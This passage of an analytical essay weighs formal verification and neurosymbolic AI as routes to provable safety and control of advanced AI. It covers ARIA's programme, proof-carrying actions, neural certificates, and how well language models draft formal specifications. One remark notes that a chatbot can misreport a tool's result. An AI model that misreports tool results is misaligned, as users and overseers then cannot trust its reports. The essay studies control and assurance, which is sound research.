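ARIA has also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity. In the current call, it invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, using AI to do much of the proving. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. The attacks are sensible because they can show that an assumption behind a proof is false.

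The programme's 2024 plan was to guarantee the behaviour of AI systems, but the funded teams now prove properties of software that AI helps to write. This is much easier because the world model only has to describe what inputs a program may receive and what an attacker can do. Ammann cites an earlier success with this approach, seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that withstood prolonged attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. However, a proof about a cryptographic library does not guarantee how the AI that wrote it will behave.

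In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) make the bolder claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. They propose building up from verified chips and sensors, because attackers have already broken verified software by exploiting the physics of the hardware it runs on.

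### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can specify harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm often fails once a system starts optimising for it. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition based on causal models, in which an action causes harm if the outcome is worse than a default level and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

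Suppose a doctor's treatment leads to an outcome worth 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another treatment would have led to 0.9. The doctor caused harm if the default is 0.6 but not if it is 0.3, although the patient lost just as much in both cases. The definition takes the default as given, so most of the disagreement about harm becomes disagreement about the default. Dalrymple and colleagues say that using the definition in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

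They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, so the problem isn't specific to theirs. This is fair, but people will rely more on a result that has been proven, so an error matters more. Their better reply is to start with narrow properties, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. They also point out that a property of a whole system can be easier to define than a property of one component. Nobody can write a formula for "this image shows a pedestrian", but "the car never hits a pedestrian" is easy to state in a world model that contains the positions of cars and people. This avoids neural predicates in the specification, but moves the difficulty to the world model, which has to describe how often the camera misses someone.

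Another objection concerns world models. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who notes that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He doubts that anyone could prove, under reasonable assumptions, that an AGI would stay close to its original goal, except for a fictitious design that needs an infeasible amount of computation.

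Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Any AI that could reliably carry out a complicated, dangerous plan would need good predictions, so good world models must be possible. And every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The last answer is the most persuasive, and it also applies to ProbLog programs, whose rules an outsider can dispute. The second is weaker because an AI could have accurate predictions in its weights that nobody can read or verify, and because an attacker needs only one plan to work, whereas a safety proof has to cover every possible plan.

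The remaining objection is that proofs about large networks establish little beyond the stability of single predictions. *On Controllability of AI* also quotes the view that proving anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems is probably impossible.

Proponents answer that nobody has to verify the network. Tegmark would require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. Another option is to have the AI write ordinary software for the job and verify the software. Checking works well when the output is a program or a schedule, because there is time to examine it, but it is harder for a network that steers a drone many times a second. For such cases, Ammann proposes a neural certificate, a second network that assigns a number to every state of the system. If a checker can prove that this number always falls as the system runs, much as the energy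 of a pendulum with friction falls, the system must settle down. Training finds the certificate, and checking it takes far less computation than finding it. A chatbot's advice involves no program to verify, and there is no agreed property to prove about it.

### Who writes the specification

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more depends on the statements they prove. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Byron Cook, who leads automated reasoning at Amazon Web Services, considers writing the specification by far the hardest part. In a January 2026 interview in El Español, *El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico* ("The future of AI is neurosymbolic, not statistical"), he says language models can now read documents and draft specifications in formal logic, which a reasoning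 program then checks. He adds that the drafts are imperfect and that translating ambiguous language into mathematical truth remains unsolved.

Bortolotti and colleagues measured how well language models draft formulas for neurosymbolic predictors. They gave eleven models descriptions of 18 tasks and scored each formula by comparing the combinations it allows with those an expert's formula allows. Their software includes Guns's CPMpy, a Python library for writing constraints, and the KLay circuits, both from Leuven.

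Their example is a rule with three yes-or-no variables, which have eight combinations:

$$(\text{green} \wedge \text{clear}) \Rightarrow \text{forward}$$

The rule that a car drives forward if the light is green and the road is clear excludes only the case where both conditions hold and the car stays still. Suppose a language model omits the road condition and writes that green implies forward. Its formula allows six of the seven correct combinations and no incorrect ones, for an F1 score of 0.92. But a car that follows it can never wait at a green light for someone still crossing.

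The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, averaged an F1 score of 0.79 across different prompts and output formats, and the worst averaged 0.04. Describing the task in detail and asking for the constraints in CPMpy both helped. With both, and with instructions to reason step by step, gpt-oss-120b wrote a formula equivalent to the expert's for 16 of the 18 tasks. All eleven models have weights that anyone can download, so the strongest commercial models may do better. A real user would also have to list the variables.

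They then built predictors with the generated formulas. On one task, gpt-oss-120b's formula allowed 1.75 times as many combinations as it should have, and the predictor's F1 score fell by only 0.03. This is reassuring for accuracy, since the network can learn from examples to avoid the extra combinations, at least on inputs like those in training. But a safety specification must not contain rules that permit too much. The experiment also can't detect small effects, because predictors whose formula was equivalent to the expert's sometimes scored 0.09 lower than those trained with the expert's own version.

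In the road example, Bortolotti and colleagues explain the formula as meaning that the car "can" move forward when the light is green and the road is clear, but the formula requires the car to move forward. It also doesn't restrict what the car does at red lights, so a car that always drives forward satisfies it. A verifier could correctly prove that such a car obeys the rule for every possible image.

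No proof can reveal this kind of mistake, because the verifier compares the car only with the formula. Someone who knows what the rule is for has to notice it. Software can help by showing that person concrete cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems produce examples on which two candidate specifications disagree, and Ammann wants tools that bring out edge cases and hidden assumptions. A list of the seven combinations that the road rule allows would expose the red-light problem immediately. The list for the driving benchmark's 21 concepts could be far too long to read, so a program has to choose which entries to show. The Leuven work on learning which explanation steps people prefer is relevant to this choice, although nobody has tested it on finding errors in specifications.

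### The public dispute

Outside research papers, the argument for neurosymbolic methods is mostly about ability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long held that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods for planning and reasoning. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a robotics study that Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz of Tufts University released in February 2026. Robots had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces one at a time without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. With three blocks, a system that combined neural networks with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts, compared with 34 per cent for the better of two purely neural models. With four blocks, which it had not seen in training, it succeeded in 78 per cent, and both neural models failed. It also used nearly a hundred times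 less energy.

The comparison has the same weakness as DeepProbLog's digit addition, because the puzzle tests planning and only one side had a planner. The drop from 95 to 78 per cent is partly due to the greater number of moves. Three blocks need at least seven moves and four need fifteen, so a robot equally reliable on each move would be expected to succeed about 90 per cent of the time with four. Marcus himself notes that the system was purpose-built and that the neurosymbolic approach is "not a panacea".

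Marcus's other evidence is weaker. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, he counts as a vindication the fact that LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, joined a company in January 2026 that "sounds like" a neurosymbolic one. The company works on reasoning and world models, but a world model can also be a neural network, as in level 1 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

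The opposing case is that general neural models keep acquiring abilities that once seemed to need special designs. ARIA's change of course is good evidence for this, because the agency had reason to favour specialised systems and still decided that they were no longer worth £18 million. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a general language model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Her reading list also includes two papers on training neural models to write formal mathematical proofs. Cook says that such training makes models more logical on other tasks too, even designing recipes, though he gives no measurements. On this view, anyone can attach a proof checker or a compiler to a strong model, so logic need not be built into the model itself.

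Whether a language model that writes proofs and submits them to a checker until one passes counts as neurosymbolic depends on the definition. The combination fits the broad definition, in which a neural network and an explicit symbolic component work together on one task, although the language model alone does not. Cook also uses the word for a model that corrects its code in response to a compiler's error messages. The combination doesn't fit the narrower definition by De Smet and De Raedt, because it doesn't sum the network's beliefs over possible worlds.

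The broad definition is better for questions of assurance because the checker guarantees that any proof it accepts is valid, however unreliable the model that wrote it. This holds only if the system can't release a result that failed the check. A chatbot that uses a calculator also has a symbolic component, but that doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the chatbot can misreport the result.

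Counting tool use as a hybrid method doesn't settle the dispute in Marcus's favour, though. If a language model with a compiler is a hybrid, then so is Claude Code, a coding tool he finds impressive but says still makes many mistakes and can't be trusted. Its failures would then be as much evidence against hybrids as its successes are for them. The success of such tools also doesn't support the design of DeepProbLog, in which the logic trains the network and gives each answer a probability. A proof checker does neither, and it doesn't reveal why the model tried a particular proof.
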